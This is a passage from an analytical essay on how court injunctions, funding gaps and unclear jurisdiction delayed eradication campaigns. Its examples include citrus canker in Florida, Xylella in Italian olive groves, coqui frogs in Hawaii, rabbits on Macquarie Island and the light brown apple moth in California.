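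The Broward judge had rejected Gottwald's methods after hearing ten days of conflicting evidence. The Supreme Court held that this was not his decision to make, and quoted the appeal court's view that "legislatures are not limited to acting only where there is scientific certainty". The legislators had relied on a published, peer-reviewed study and nearly twenty years of experience with canker. The justices said it was reasonable to choose 1,900 feet, but did not say it was the right distance.

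The judgment did not settle what a healthy tree is worth. According to WFSU's *Brian P. Patchen v. Florida Dept. of Agriculture* (2003), two lower courts awarded Brian Patchen and his wife nothing for six fruit-bearing trees because the trees had no market value when the state destroyed them. This reasoning could make any condemned tree worthless. In *Haire*, the justices warned that a healthy garden tree does not necessarily lose its value because it stands inside the circle. *State Loses Major Canker-Sore Takings Case*, by Herbold and Eckley, summarises a later case in which an appeal court held that the state had taken private property and owed the owners millions of dollars.

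By the end of the programme, the state had destroyed about 850,000 residential trees. Compensation of $100 for each tree would have cost $85 million, less than a tenth of the nearly $1 billion spent on the programme. A generous offer at the start might have been cheaper than years of litigation, but it would not have satisfied everybody, since some owners were attached to their trees and others did not believe the science.

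### What the courts delayed and what the storms did

Six months after the *Haire* decision, the first of three hurricanes and a tropical storm crossed Florida. Until then, canker had mainly affected the south of the state, and the 1,900-foot rule seemed to work on small outbreaks. The Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services lists 12 local quarantines elsewhere in the state that it lifted between February 2002 and July 2004. Many of those outbreaks were in commercial groves, and several owners had cooperated with the felling.

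Eradication was a much larger task in the south-east, where Miami-Dade County alone eventually had more than 177,000 infected residential trees. Before the state adopted the rule that his study inspired, Gottwald had already concluded that canker was too widespread to eradicate, according to the business magazine Florida Trend. He told the growers this, but they obtained $175 million of public money to try anyway. If he was right, eradication was already impossible when the injunctions came. The successes elsewhere suggest that he was somewhat too pessimistic about the rest of the state, but they are little evidence of what was possible in Miami.

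The injunctions kept infected trees standing in the south-east, and people and storms could carry the disease further. Legislative staff blamed the injunctions for continued spread there and said that some property owners had also moved canker to other counties. At least one such move happened too early for the lawsuits to have caused it. In September 2004 inspectors traced an outbreak on Pine Island, on the Gulf coast, to a lime tree that somebody had probably brought from the south-east about eight years before.

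The storms of 2004 then spread canker much further than people had. *Post-hurricane analysis of citrus canker II* (Gottwald and Irey, 2007) used infections found after the storms to estimate how far wind and rain together carry the bacteria, and recorded distances of up to 56 km. Felling trees within 1,900 feet of an infected one does little to stop spread over such distances. In one grove in Charlotte County, inspectors found 11,000 infected trees in October 2004.

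Crews felled 120,000 trees a week in 2005, but about 32,000 acres of condemned groves were still standing when Hurricane Wilma arrived on 24 October. At the programme's average of 129 trees per acre, clearing them would have taken another eight months. Gottwald and Irey estimated that Wilma's damage would add about 170,000 acres, roughly a quarter of Florida's commercial citrus. Clearing those acres at the same pace would have taken three and a half years, with a new hurricane season every summer. Removal could no longer keep up with the spread, so one of the basic conditions for eradication was no longer met.

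Their estimate was rough because it was extrapolated from one part of the state. Officials and growers allowed for an error of 25 per cent, and the conclusion would have been the same at the lower end. They also considered smaller circles. In a second version of the calculation, a radius of 100 feet would have reduced the loss from 159,000 acres to about 38,000, but it would have left more infected trees behind and prolonged the campaign. The growers had wanted the felling to save their industry, and they did not want to lose a quarter of it for an uncertain result.

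The federal government stopped paying for canker eradication in January 2006. In *Plant-related quarantine, domestic*, the U.S. Department of Agriculture explained that about 75 per cent of commercial groves lay within five miles of a place where inspectors had found the disease. Florida's legislature repealed the 1,900-foot rule that year. The state had destroyed 16.5 million trees, and The Produce News' *For Florida agency, canker eradication program not easy to relinquish* describes the anger of residents who felt they had lost healthy trees for nothing.

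The storms made eradication impossible, but the court orders may have left more canker for the storms to spread. Without the orders, crews might have felled many more trees in the south-east by August 2004, though they would probably not have cleared the whole state of canker. Inspectors were still finding infected trees that month in groves in De Soto and Highlands counties, outside the area where the last injunction had stopped the felling, and a hurricane could spread canker from there too.

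### Olive trees in Apulia

*Xylella fastidiosa* lives in the vessels that carry water through a plant. Researchers first found it in Europe in 2013, in olive trees near Lecce, in southern Apulia. Insects spread it, and they can travel almost 100 metres in 12 days, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019). An infected tree may look healthy for some time before its branches dry out, so felling was as hard to explain to owners as it had been in Miami.

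In 2015 the European Commission ordered member states to immediately remove plants infected with Xylella and all potential host plants within 100 metres of them, even those without symptoms. The Italian government had appointed Giuseppe Silletti as special commissioner for the emergency, and his plan included felling and burning trees and spraying insecticide. Farmers protested and went to court. Scientific American's *Mistrust of Scientists Is Allowing the Xylella Bacterium to Kill Italy's Olive Trees* describes forestry agents arriving with chainsaws without notice. Farmers insisted that many of the marked trees were healthy, but the Commission's order also covered healthy trees near infected ones.

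On 18 December 2015 prosecutors in Lecce announced that they were investigating Silletti and nine scientists, and ordered an immediate halt to the felling and spraying, as reported in Scientific American's *Italian Scientists under Investigation after Olive-Tree Deaths*. The suspected offences included spreading a plant disease, making false statements in public documents and damaging natural beauty, according to Olive Oil Times. The forestry corps seized the condemned trees, which meant nobody was allowed to cut them down.

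Scientists and officials thus faced criminal proceedings, as the organisers of the squirrel trial at Racconigi had. But in Lecce the prosecutors also disputed the science. Cataldo Motta, the chief prosecutor, said in BBC News' *Italy halts EU-ordered olive tree cull* that some trees tested positive without drying out and that some dried-out trees tested negative. The first observation is expected if symptoms take a long time to appear. The second suggests that something else can also dry out olive trees, but it does not show that *Xylella* is harmless.

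Researchers were also divided, which must have encouraged the sceptics. In a report on the dispute, the Accademia dei Lincei (2017), Italy's national academy of sciences, said it did not understand the conflict between scientists from Bari and Lecce. It had no doubt that the bacterium was a serious danger to Europe.

In a second legal challenge, owners asked the regional administrative court of Lazio, in Rome, to annul the removal orders. The court suspended the orders and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid, according to the POnTE project's *The Court of Justice of the European Union on the Xylella fastidiosa* (2016). On 9 June 2016 the EU judges upheld the decision. They found that removing healthy-looking plants near infected ones was proportionate to the aim of protecting plant health and justified by the precautionary principle, under which authorities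 may act against a serious risk before they have full proof of it.

Seven weeks later the prosecutors released 2,223 olive trees that had been under seizure for about seven months. According to ANSA (2016), they said that the state of emergency was over and the trees were no longer at risk of felling. The Commission had just opened new proceedings against Italy for acting too slowly. In September 2019 the EU court gave its second judgment, finding that Italy had broken EU law by failing to remove infected trees promptly. Italian courts and prosecutors had stopped the felling.

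The criminal case was dismissed. Granitto's *Charges Dropped Against Scientists in Lecce Xylella Case* reported that the investigators still criticised the officials for omissions and mismanagement, and passed part of the inquiry to prosecutors in Bari.

### Whether *Xylella* could have been eradicated

Eradication from the province of Lecce was probably impossible by the time the prosecutors acted. *Italian Scientists Vilified in Wake of Olive-Tree Deaths* (Abbott, 2015) reported in June, six months before the seizure, that the bacterium was already endemic there, which ruled out complete removal. The regional government had decided to treat the area as an open-air laboratory, where researchers could study the disease and critics could test their own theories.

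There may have been an earlier chance to eradicate the bacterium in 2013, but nobody has demonstrated this. Trees were already dying when researchers identified it, so it had probably been spreading for some time. The Commission's 100-metre rule came two years after the discovery. If eradication was still possible in 2013, slow decisions by the authorities are more likely than court proceedings to have ended that chance.

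The seizure could still have done harm further north, where the aim was containment. A 100-metre circle roughly matches the distance an insect can cover in 12 days. If felling starts seven months after inspectors draw the circle, the insects may have left it long before, and the owner loses healthy trees for little benefit. Delay therefore makes such a rule less effective and harder to justify to the people it affects. It is unclear how much further *Xylella* spread because of the seizure, since the disease would have advanced to some extent anyway.

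### Entry, proportion and proof

Florida's courts let inspectors enter a garden against the owner's will, but only with a warrant that named the address. In February 2024, a California court allowed the state to search private property across 554 square miles for invasive fruit flies without listing addresses. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that defends property rights, opposes the warrant and compares it to the general warrants of British customs agents before American independence. Listing addresses takes time, but Florida's experience suggests that a broad warrant can cause a longer delay if a judge later strikes it down.

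Courts in Florida and Luxembourg allowed the destruction of healthy trees, and neither required proof that a particular tree was infected. This is hard to avoid when a disease spreads before symptoms appear, because authorities who waited for symptoms would often fell the source after the bacteria had reached other trees. But a poor estimate of how far the disease spreads can lead to the felling of a great many trees, and an owner who has only ten days and may raise only one question cannot expose the error. Florida's 125-foot rule was based on a scientific study, yet it failed badly because conditions in Miami were different.

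One safeguard is to have experts outside the agency check the estimate. The Commission relied on the European Food Safety Authority, whose opinions are not legally binding. *The Italian Xylella Case* (2017), a commentary on the EU judgment, discusses whether judges can review such opinions indirectly. A court that finds an error in the advice behind a felling order can correct the order, whereas a criminal investigation of the advisers gives scientists a reason to refuse to advise in the next outbreak.

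After new research by the Authority and experience with other outbreaks, the Commission reduced the felling radius for *Xylella* from 100 metres to 50 and limited felling mainly to infected plants and others of the same species, according to Hortipoint, a Dutch horticultural publisher. Halving the radius cut the area to a quarter. Owners who had called the earlier rule excessive could feel partly vindicated, but the judges in 2016 had to assess it by what the Commission knew at the time.

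## Late money and unclear jurisdiction

Late funding and unclear jurisdiction can delay an eradication for years, even without public opposition or lawsuits. The coqui, a small frog from Puerto Rico, spread across the island of Hawaii while officials had no approved poison for it, little money and no clear idea who was responsible. The Australian and Tasmanian governments argued over who should pay to clear Macquarie Island of rabbits and rats, but that eradication succeeded. Europe did not eliminate the ruddy duck by 2025 as planned, partly because the ducks fly between countries.

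### Why authorities are slow when nobody objects

Officials who ask for money early have little local damage to point to, but they can point to damage elsewhere. Hawaii formed a group to keep out the brown tree snake while it was still only a threat, probably because people knew what it had done to the birds of Guam. There was no such warning about the coqui frog, since Puerto Ricans are fond of it. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2000) reported that Fred Kraus, of the state's Division of Forestry and Wildlife, complained at a conference in August 2000 that people had heard about the frogs two years earlier "and did nothing". He wanted the state to deal with snakes while it still could.

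The people who would have to pay for an early eradication are often not the ones who would benefit. Hawaii's growers sold a record $83.4 million of flowers and nursery plants in 2000, according to the Hawaii Department of Agriculture's *Statewide Efforts to Eradicate and Control the Coqui Frog and Future Outlook* (2007). A strict quarantine on potted plants would have cost them money, but much of the benefit would have gone to homeowners who had never heard a coqui and did not know they were at risk. The same problem arises between countries. Petrachi notes that the French and Swiss governments have condemned Italy for doing too little about its grey squirrels. Italy, however, would have to pay for most of the trapping.

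Governments usually grant money for one year at a time, and a gap in funding may cause an eradication to fail. In the worked example, 500 animals are left after the crew's first year. If the legislature provides no money for the second year, the population grows back to 1,000. The crew then has to start again, having killed 1,500 animals without eradicating the population.

Many offices may deal with invasive species without any of them being responsible for a particular species. *Filling the Gaps in the Fight Against Invasive Species* (Ikuma, Sugano and Mardfin, 2002), a study for Hawaii's legislature of how the state organised this work, found that problems of jurisdiction, organisation or procedure frequently delayed the response to new infestations, in some cases until the pest had spread beyond control. It listed 25 agreements, committees and laws through which agencies cooperated, and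 concluded that the agencies were willing to work together, but no single authority was responsible for the whole problem.

One of those agreements made the state's agriculture department responsible for keeping new species out, and the Department of Land and Natural Resources responsible for eradicating those already there. A frog in a potted plant on its way from Hawaii Island to Maui does not clearly fall under either responsibility. Ikuma and colleagues called the spread of pests between the islands a major problem that was largely unregulated. The departments also disagreed on whether farming or native wildlife should come first, and some agencies had a mandate to maintain destructive animals for hunters.

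Every agency the researchers asked named money as its greatest problem. Hawaii's state budget had no programme devoted solely to invasive species. A coalition of agencies and private groups estimated that Hawaii needed $49.8 million a year. Four state departments together spent $8.5 million in 1999 and $11.1 million in 2000, or 17 and 22 per cent of that amount. The study puts the state's share at only 12 to 15 per cent, which matches the agriculture department's spending alone. The estimate of need may be high, since some of the agencies behind it would have received the money, but the shortfall was still large.

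### Coqui frogs in Hawaii

The coqui frog reached Hawaii in about 1988, hidden in potted plants. Its eggs hatch directly into tiny frogs, so it needs no pond, and both frogs and eggs can travel in a plant pot. A female can lay about 1,400 eggs a year, and the young mature in about eight months. Males call through the night at 80 to 90 decibels, about as loud as a lawnmower.

Beard and Pitt's *Eleutherodactylus coqui Thomas (Caribbean tree frog)* (2012) reports eight populations of the frog in 1998, on the islands of Hawaii and Maui. By 2001 there were more than 200 on Hawaii, 36 on Maui, 14 on Oahu and two on Kauai. On Hawaii and Maui together, the number had doubled about every seven months. Some of these populations had probably existed unreported in 1998, which would make the true growth slower. But at close to that rate, an agency that waits a year for its next budget faces about three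 times as many populations.

In *Neotropical frogs in Hawaii*, Campbell and Kraus (2002) gave the lack of control techniques as a primary reason why nobody had mounted a significant coordinated effort against the frogs. They also cited lack of money, unclear jurisdiction and "bureaucratic inertia". Both had worked on the frogs for government agencies, so they had first-hand knowledge of the problem but were not neutral.

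Traps caught too few frogs, and the pesticides that nurseries used were meant for insects and other invertebrates. Researchers began looking for a better method in 1998 and screened 35 pesticides, medicines, foods and detergent-like chemicals in the laboratory. Caffeine worked best, and in field trials a single spray of a 2 per cent caffeine solution left no detectable frogs on the treated plots.

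Campbell was talking publicly about caffeine in August 2000, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not permit its use until 27 September 2001. The permit lasted one year and required data on other species, soil and groundwater. Few people used the spray, partly because of the paperwork and the price. The EPA never approved it for wider use, mainly because of concerns about human health.

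Those 13 months were nearly two doubling times, though part of them presumably went on field trials and the application. Hydrated lime, a cheap caustic powder, took longer. Campbell and Kraus mentioned it in 2002 as a possible alternative that still needed proper tests, but the EPA did not allow its use until April 2005, when it granted permission for three years. Citric acid, a common food additive, also proved effective and needed no such exemption. If researchers had identified it in 1998, crews could probably have started spraying years earlier.

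Officials might have slowed the frogs without any chemical by stopping infested nurseries from selling plants, because the frogs at first spread mainly through the nursery trade. Agriculture department staff had proposed an enforceable rule on moving infested plants, but it was still not in force in 2002. Campbell and Kraus thought a quarantine would have been very hard to impose on a major industry that had no simple, cheap way to treat its plants. Hot water can kill the frogs in potted plants, but nobody tested it as a quarantine treatment until late 2000.

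The coqui also had defenders. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that in September 2001 Puerto Rico's representative in Congress called the frog a national symbol and asked for an end to any eradication programme. Some people in Hawaii released frogs in new places, and Beard and Pitt report that they did so partly to show that the species was too widespread to eradicate. These releases made eradication harder, but the protest from Puerto Rico came too late to explain the spread between 1998 and 2001.

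Campbell and Kraus called the invasion a "formerly eradicable problem" in the title of a companion article. That is plausible for 1998, when there were eight populations, because people can remove a small group of frogs by hand. But one of the two original introductions was in Maliko Gulch, on Maui, where the terrain hampered even later crews that had helicopters and a sprinkler system. On the island of Hawaii, Campbell and Kraus considered eradication unrealistic by 2002, given the progress up to then. If they were right, the lack of a method before 2001 did more to prevent eradication there than the lack of money afterwards. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because a larger research budget in 1998 might have produced a method sooner.

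### Money for four islands

Hawaii began a major campaign against the coqui frog in about 2005, and in 2006 the legislature provided $2 million. Of this, $1.8 million went to the island of Hawaii, the only island where the Hawaii Department of Agriculture considered the frogs too widespread to eradicate. The department argued that reducing their numbers there would make them less likely to reinfest other islands. This is a good reason for containment, but of the islands where eradication was still possible, Maui received only $100,000, and Oahu and Kauai $50,000 each.

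The money soon ran down, as Beard and Pitt show.

| Year | State money for frog control | Area treated on the island of Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $2,000,000 | – |
| 2007 | $800,000 | 415 hectares |
| 2008 | $400,000 | 340 hectares |
| 2009 | $100,000 | 147 hectares |

It would have cost an estimated $2.3 million a year to keep Oahu and Kauai free of coquis, clear Maui and maintain control on Hawaii. The 2006 grant came close to that amount, but the 2009 grant would not have covered even the $150,000 needed for Kauai. Counties and the federal government also paid for control, so the state's share was not the whole budget.

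Between 2006 and 2008, the area infested with coqui frogs on the island of Hawaii grew from 2,800 to at least 25,000 hectares, though better mapping may account for some of the increase. Crews treated little more than 1 per cent of that area in 2008. Officials later gave up on eradication and turned to control, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Coqui frog battle switches from eradication to control*.

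The results were much better on islands with few frogs. Kauai's one breeding population covered about ten acres (4 hectares) when people discovered it in 2001. Crews cleared vegetation and sprayed citric acid, and officials declared the island free of coquis in June 2012, the Maui Invasive Species Committee reports. The work took eleven years partly because some of the last frogs were on private land that the state did not enter.

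On Oahu, several agencies eradicated the only wild coqui population, but inspectors found another infestation at Waimanalo in early 2021. *Volunteers Assist COQUI Frog Control Efforts On O'Ahu* (Office of the Governor of Hawaii, 2025) reports that volunteers and staff were still catching frogs there on Thursday evenings four years later. As long as the island of Hawaii is full of frogs and ships plants to the other islands, those islands need money for inspection every year.

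Crews had eradicated seven of Maui's 14 population centres by about 2010. The Maui Invasive Species Committee now counts 26 cleared sites.

### Rabbits and rats on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island lies about halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica and covers 12,785 hectares. It belongs to the state of Tasmania, but as a World Heritage site it is also a federal responsibility. Sealers and whalers brought rabbits, rats and mice there in the 19th century. After managers removed the last feral cat in 2000, the rabbit population grew further, to about 100,000, ten times its size in the mid-1980s.

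Managers began planning to eradicate all three species in 2004. About two years later, Jenkin wrote in the Tasmanian Times that "the technology exists, the plan has been written", but that there was still no money. Unlike in Hawaii, the method was not in doubt, because helicopters had already dropped bait successfully on Campbell Island in New Zealand.

By early 2007 the Macquarie Island eradication plan was expected to cost A$16.5 million. Malcolm Turnbull, the federal environment minister, offered A$8.25 million and asked Tasmania to pay the rest. Paula Wriedt, his Tasmanian counterpart, replied that the island was a national issue and that the federal government, with a surplus of A$10 billion, should pay the full cost. The ABC's *Act now on Macquarie Is pests, Opposition says* (2007) called this a stalemate.

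Each government would presumably rather have paid half than see the seabirds disappear, but would have preferred the other to pay everything. As long as each expected the other to give in, both had a reason to wait. Neither minister suffered much from the delay. According to The Independent's *Macquarie's feral cats*, rabbits had eaten away the vegetation around the only known Australian breeding site of the grey-headed albatross, which had about 80 breeding pairs on the island. In one colony of light-mantled sooty albatrosses, almost half the nesting birds failed to raise a chick in a single season. Blue petrels could breed only on offshore rock stacks.

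A delay of weeks could also set the work back a year, because the helicopters had to spread the bait in winter, when most of the birds were at sea, and the last supply ship of the summer left Hobart in early April. Conservationists warned that if the people and equipment were not on board, the work would have to wait until 2008.

The two governments settled the dispute later in 2007. The federal government told the foundation Rabbit-Free Australia that it had committed A$12.3 million. Tasmania committed almost the same amount, A$12.28 million over six financial years, according to a budget hearing published by Kerry Finch (2009), a member of the state's parliament. This was the equal split that Turnbull had offered, but the total budget had grown by about half. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the increase, which may simply reflect a more realistic plan.

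An agreement before the ship sailed would probably have helped less than the conservationists thought. After the money was secured, the managers needed another three years of planning before they first attempted baiting, according to Springer's *Invasive mammal eradication on Macquarie Island* (2014). The main baiting took place in 2011. A WWF official said in early 2007 that the governments should have settled the matter a year before. If the official was right, the argument over money accounts for about one of the seven years between the start of planning and the baiting, and three at most.

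After the baiting, hunters with dogs searched for survivors. In April 2014 the project manager, Keith Springer, announced that nobody had detected a rabbit, rat or mouse for two and a half years, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Pests eradicated from Macquarie Island*. Cooper (2014) reported in *The Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project gets formally assessed* that the official evaluation found the project had finished a year early and about 20 per cent under budget. Ten years later the Tasmanian Government (2024) described lush vegetation on once barren slopes and the return of burrowing petrels.

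As on Lord Howe, the animals could not leave the island, so eradication was still possible after the delay. The helicopters had to bait the whole island however many rabbits lived there. It also helped that Tasmania promised its money for six years, long enough to pay for the search after the baiting. The state's environment minister told the 2009 hearing that the team could not leave a single animal alive, since it might be pregnant, and asked how anyone would start such an expensive project again. With yearly grants like Hawaii's, a new government could have cut the hunters' pay once the rabbits seemed to be gone.

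### Ruddy ducks and the slowest country

Ruddy ducks can return to a European country that has eradicated them by flying in from one that has not, whereas rabbits have no neighbouring land from which to return to Macquarie Island. The ruddy duck comes from North America and interbreeds with Europe's native white-headed duck, which may cease to exist as a distinct species if enough hybrids survive.

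Members of the Bern Convention, a wildlife treaty, have had a joint plan against the ruddy duck since the 1990s. In 2020 the treaty's standing committee recommended that all members carry out the latest version without delay. The aim was functional extinction in the wild by 2025, meaning that any remaining ducks would be too few to matter. In December 2024 the committee welcomed the countries' progress but agreed that they would miss the target, according to the *Report on the 44nd Bern Convention Standing Committee* by FACE, the European hunters' federation. The committee asked experts to draft a new plan for 2026 to 2030, and the subject was on its agenda again in December 2025, according to the Bern Convention's *Meeting Report* (2026).

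The committee gave three reasons: the situation in the countries that had reported, the mobility of the ducks, and the growing effort needed to remove the last ones. The third would apply even if every country had worked equally hard. Because of the second, one slow country can undo the work of others. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a slow country still has 500 ducks and 2 per cent of them fly to a neighbour each year. The neighbour then receives ten new ducks a year, however thoroughly it has cleared its own lakes. It has to keep paying for observers and marksmen until the ducks across the border are gone.

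This also gives every country less reason to act. A country without white-headed ducks pays for a benefit that goes mostly to others, and one that clears its ruddy ducks early must keep looking for them until the other countries finish. FACE's account of the meeting does not single out a country, so it does not prove that a particular government caused the failure. But a plan that depends on every member can fail because of one, and a recommendation gives the others little power to make that member act faster.

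### Deadlines and agreed shares

The European Union has replaced recommendations with legal duties, including the three-month deadline for starting to eradicate a listed species. Petrachi explains that an EU regulation binds governments directly, whereas a directive has no direct effect until each country writes it into national law. Using a regulation therefore removes one step where a slow parliament could delay the work.

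The deadline starts only when a state has detected the species and told the Commission, so it doesn't apply while an office leaves a sighting unconfirmed for months. It also doesn't provide money. A state that does not want to pay can still claim the exception for disproportionate cost, but the two-month limit prevents it from postponing the decision indefinitely. In a case like Hawaii's in 1998, when there was no good way to kill the frogs, officials could have claimed the exception for technically unfeasible eradications.

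There is little evidence so far that the regulation shortens delays. A test would have to compare the time between detection and the first removals before and after the regulation took effect. Italy's record with the grey squirrel is mixed. The national plan was slow to appear, although the three-month rule is meant for new arrivals, not long-established populations. The removal in Friuli-Venezia Giulia after the 2021 sightings is the kind of response the rule is meant to produce, but the region might have acted without it.

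An agreement on who pays can be useful even without a deadline. Governments should find it easier to agree on their shares before a pest arrives, because none of them knows yet where it will land and who will want the others to contribute. Australia's governments have standing agreements on this. Under one of these, the National Environmental Biosecurity Response Agreement of 2012, the federal government pays half the shared cost of eradicating a new pest that threatens the environment, and the states and territories pay the other half. The governments must still agree that eradication is feasible and worth the money, but they have already settled the basic split.

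Such an agreement would not have covered Macquarie Island, where rabbits had lived for more than a century, but the dispute there suggests how much time a fixed split can save. Tasmania and the federal government eventually paid half each, and they might have saved about a year by starting from that rule. The rabbits did more damage to the albatross colonies in that time, but they were confined to the island. A year's delay could make it impossible to eradicate a frog whose populations double about every seven months.

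Hawaii needed a remedy within a single government. Ikuma and colleagues recommended a single administrator for invasive species and dedicated funding, but warned that even these would not solve the problem. By 2007 the state had a council to keep an overview and seek funds, and the heads of the agriculture and natural resources departments chaired it jointly. Under this arrangement, state funding for coqui control fell by 95 per cent in three years.

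## Whether delay was the cause, and when the objectors were right

Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often delay ruins an eradication, because people remember the ones that went badly. Reviews of many campaigns are a better guide, and they suggest that it helps to start early and while the population is small. But they contain almost no information about public opposition, and they leave out campaigns that opponents prevented from starting. Sometimes the objectors have a good case, as they did against spraying for a moth in California and against a fox hunt in Tasmania.

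### What the reviews found

*Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) covers 173 campaigns against 94 species of plants, invertebrates and plant diseases. The campaigns began between 1914 and 2009, and 88 (51 per cent) succeeded. The researchers looked for patterns using classification trees, which repeatedly split the campaigns into two groups to separate successes from failures as cleanly as possible.

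Among the things managers can influence, the size of the infested area mattered most. Two-thirds of campaigns against infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares (49 km²) succeeded, compared with one-third of those against larger ones. For the larger infestations, 47 per cent of campaigns succeeded if they began within 11 months of detection, and 15 per cent if they began later. In another version of the analysis, which covered all the campaigns, the threshold was about four years.

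These figures fit the view that delay makes eradications fail, but they don't prove it. If an infestation grew over time, the researchers recorded its largest size, so a campaign that failed for some other reason could end up among the large infestations and exaggerate the effect of area. They also counted campaigns still under way at the end of 2009 as failures. An earlier study by the same group, covering 136 campaigns, found that only the extent of the infestation, not reaction time, had a significant effect on success.

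Reaction time also leaves out much of the delay that opponents cause. It ends when the campaign starts, so it doesn't count later interruptions such as the injunctions against felling citrus trees in Florida.

Pluess and colleagues wanted to include public support, but hardly anyone had recorded it. They asked managers instead how well the parties had worked together. Of the 148 who replied, 120 said cooperation had worked well and only one said there had been none. Managers may have overrated the cooperation, and such uniform answers cannot explain why half the campaigns failed. Difficult access, including to private land, did not help predict the outcome in the main analysis. But only 31 campaigns had any such difficulty on record, and access did seem to matter on islands.

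Robertson and colleagues reviewed 15 large campaigns to remove mammals, three of which failed. In two of the failures, low effort was a more likely cause than opposition. One was the British mink campaign of the 1960s. The other was an attempt to clear grey squirrels from part of Thetford forest in eastern England, with the equivalent of about one half-time trapper for three years. The number of squirrels in the central area kept rising, and trappers failed to catch some radio-tagged animals that lived there. Little is known about the third failure, a campaign against the edible dormouse in the early 1900s.

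A slow start did not always prevent success. Five of the 12 successful removals, including that of the coypu, dealt with animals that had been present for a long time and had spread widely. The other seven, five of them against muskrats, could count as rapid responses.

Birand and colleagues give a success rate of nearly 88 per cent for mammal eradications on islands, citing Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*. When rodent eradications fail, the suspected reasons are mostly technical: some animals avoid the bait, others eat too little of it, and some live where no bait has landed. Often nobody can identify a single cause. Judging by this evidence alone, opposition rarely makes an eradication fail.

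### Campaigns that never began

Opposition may have most of its effect before a campaign starts, but databases of eradications record only attempts. For example, the stalled plan to poison the mice on the Farallon Islands would not count as a failure, because nobody has dropped any bait.

Holmes, Spatz and colleagues (2019), in *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*, give some idea of how many eradications have yet to be done. They identified 292 islands where removing invasive mammals would help highly threatened animals and seemed technically feasible, judging by the island's size and human population. They then asked 116 conservation practitioners when work, including planning, could begin, given national politics, local acceptance, the people living on the island and the country's experience with eradications. Fifty-four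 replied.

| When an eradication could begin | Islands | Share of islands with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| By 2020 | 107 | 49% |
| By 2030 | 62 | 28% |
| Not in the foreseeable future | 49 | 22% |
| Unknown or no reply | 74 | – |

If these answers are right and 88 per cent of attempts succeed, then of every 100 such islands, 22 will have no eradication attempt in the foreseeable future, and attempts will fail on about nine of the other 78. Social and political obstacles would prevent more than twice as many eradications as failures in the field would.

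This is only a rough estimate. The answers are forecasts, and where experts could not agree, Holmes and colleagues used the later date. Some experts also considered technical problems, such as the risk that animals would return, so opposition does not explain all 49 islands they ruled out. On the other hand, the initial selection had already excluded islands with many inhabitants, where opposition may be most common.

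The missing campaigns might also have failed more often than the recorded ones, because more of them would probably have involved settlements like the one on Lord Howe. Campaigns with political support can also fail. Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, ranked among the most valuable islands where experts thought work could begin by 2020, but Birand and colleagues list the eradication attempt there among recent failures.

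Another difficulty is that the people who run eradications write many of the histories. For example, *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) was written by people who had worked on a project that removed more than 140,000 goats. It concludes that island size was no longer the main limit on such work, and argues that the new obstacles were bureaucracy, money, political will and the approval of the people affected.

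The team had good evidence that people could undo an eradication. Goats had reappeared on cleared islands nine times since 2000, and some local people had threatened to release more to pressure the national park over fishing permits. But a goat on a cleared island might also be a survivor that the hunters had missed. The team distinguished new goats from survivors by their coat colour or by fishermen's reports of releases. Managers who blame opponents for a failed eradication should present a similar check.

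### The light brown apple moth

In early 2007 a retired entomologist identified a light brown apple moth, an Australian insect, in his backyard in Berkeley, California. The California agriculture department warned that the moth could cost the state billions of dollars a year. A working group of ten scientists recommended eradication, mainly with a synthetic copy of the scent (pheromone) that attracts males to females. With enough of it in the air, males have trouble finding a mate.

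The plan was to spray about 450,000 acres (1,800 km²) from the air every month for nine months a year, over five to seven years. *Failure by design* (Carey, Harder and colleagues, 2022), a history written by critics of the programme, puts the population of the regions concerned at 8 to 10 million. An emergency declaration allowed the department to start without an environmental review.

On 1 November 2007 a court refused to stop aerial spraying against the light brown apple moth, according to the County of Santa Cruz's *Update on CDFA Spraying for LBAM* (2007). People made more than 600 complaints of ill health after planes sprayed parts of Monterey and Santa Cruz counties, though the complaints do not establish that the spray caused the illnesses.

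The following April the department told a court that postponing the summer's spraying could lead to a larger infestation and more use of conventional insecticides, as Beyond Pesticides' *CA Defends Spray Plan for Moth, Critics Charge Scare Tactics* (2008) reported. But on 24 April a Santa Cruz court ruled that the moth posed no immediate threat to agriculture, and on 12 May a Monterey court required an environmental report before any more aerial spraying, according to Rovella's *Court cases shut down aerial spraying*. ABC7 News' *Judge halts moth spraying in Santa Cruz Co* reported that the governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, had also postponed all spraying until at least 18 August for more safety tests.

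The state then gave up aerial spraying and turned to sterile males, which mate without producing young. James Carey, an entomologist, and Daniel Harder, a botanist, objected that researchers had studied this method in 12 moth species and eradicated none. According to Growing Produce's *California Moth Eradication Plan Draws Fire*, officials answered that the working group's experts would not have continued with a method they thought would fail.

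Opponents also petitioned the federal Department of Agriculture to reclassify the moth as a pest that needed no official action. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine its draft reply. The council's *Review of the U.S. Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection* (2009) found that the department was within its authority but had not adequately explained how far the moth would spread or how much harm it would do. The reviewers also warned that catches were rising partly because there were more traps. They could not tell how long the moth had been in California.

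The state completed an environmental report on eradicating the moth. "At the last minute", it approved a seven-year control programme instead, because new information indicated that eradication was no longer attainable, according to Justia's *North Coast Rivers Alliance v. Kawamura*. In December 2015 an appeal court invalidated the report because it had not considered control as an alternative, according to CEQA Developments' *CDFA Program EIR Violates CEQA* (2016). The federal department lifted its quarantine in December 2021, saying that the moth had done less damage than expected and that growers' ordinary pest management worked against it.

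Eradication was probably impossible even before the courts delayed it. The department had warned that delay would let the moth spread, and the number of counties with moths did rise from 11 in spring 2008 to 17 in 2009. But inspectors had found the moth in the first 11 counties little more than a year after its discovery, which suggests that it had arrived well before 2007. There was also no good evidence that the pheromone could eradicate such a widespread insect. In May 2008 Carey and two other entomologists wrote to the U.S. secretary of agriculture that eradication was impossible and unnecessary. They were probably right that it was impossible, though nobody carried out the full plan.

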